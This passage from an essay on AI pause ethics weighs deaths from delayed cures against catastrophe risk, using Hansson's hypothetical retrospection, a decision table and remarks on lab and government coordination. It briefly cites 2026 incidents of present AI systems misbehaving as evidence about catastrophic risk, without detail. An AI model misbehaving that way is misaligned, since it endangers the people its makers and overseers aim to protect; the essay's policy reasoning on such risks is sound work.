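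The calculation depends on the delay making people safer, which a unilateral pause may not do. It also depends on slower AI development delaying every cure. Existing systems can keep helping medical researchers while companies postpone training larger ones, and Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. The delay may therefore lead to well under ten million deaths.

The total also doesn't show a conflict between people. A man with a year to live could reasonably want everyone to race, since he has little to lose and might gain decades. His granddaughter could wait two years for the benefits, and she would be risking most of her life. Racing would expose her to that risk for his sake and without her consent, while delay would take away his best chance of living longer for her sake. Her claim is stronger if people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but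 he may answer that withholding a cure is also something the government does to him.

In that future, the government can tell the widow that it delayed because nobody then knew whether the danger was small, and that her children were among the people it was trying to protect. That is a serious defence of a short delay during which researchers worked hard on safety, but it would be much weaker if the pause had lasted ten years because no official wanted responsibility for ending it.

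### The premises that turn the verdict

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the main disagreements among people concerned with AI policy, including how difficult it is to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, how soon dangerous systems will arrive, whether states could agree to a long halt, and whether anybody would win a race. In a hypothetical retrospection, the decider therefore needs justified beliefs about how probable catastrophe is, what a pause would achieve, and whether she can get an agreement.

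| What the decider justifiably believes | Hardest to defend | Easiest to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is extremely improbable | A long pause | Racing on, with ordinary precautions |
| Catastrophe is a real possibility, time would reduce it, agreement is attainable | Racing on | Slowing down under the agreement |
| The same, but agreement is not attainable | Racing on without conditions | Pausing alone or continuing with conditions, depending on the rival |
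| Catastrophe is a real possibility, and no amount of time would reduce it | Racing on | Never building such systems, if others can be stopped too |

The 2026 incidents have made the first row harder to justify. Someone who still believes it needs an argument that the misbehaviour of present systems is weak evidence about later ones. One possible argument is that companies fix the faults they discover, and AI may turn out to be one of their best tools for finding them, as Amodei says. But anyone who relies on this argument should want companies to look for faults thoroughly before they go on.

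Uncertainty about the probabilities often makes more options permissible, but it does not favour racing. A laboratory that does not know whether its next system could kill people is like Hansson's builder, who has to look before he throws the brick. A state considering a pause also has to investigate the risks before it acts, because pausing can hurt people if it lets a dictatorship take the lead in AI.

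In the third row, there may be no option that is defensible in every branch under Hansson's method. The fallback rule then requires the decider to compare how wrong it would be to contribute to a disaster herself with how wrong it would be to leave the work to somebody worse. People can disagree about this comparison even if they agree on every probability.

They can also disagree about which futures are bad. Amodei fears that authoritarian states will use AI to dominate others, and someone might accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to avoid that. Someone else might think that a people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, considers horrific futures under human control about as urgent a concern as those under AI control, and doubts that pushing for a pause is the best way to reduce both risks. A decider who shares his view has to consider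 how people would use their power if they kept control of AI.

It is also unclear how several deciders should use the method together. Each laboratory can say that governments should have acted, and Amodei and Altman have both asked for common rules. A government can say that it could not act without its rivals. Each defence might be good enough on its own, but the disaster could still happen. The people harmed would then have no single choice to complain about, although many people had seen the danger and waited for somebody else to act. A laboratory or government can weaken the excuse of waiting for others by stating now what it would do if they agreed, so that at least one of them has to reply.
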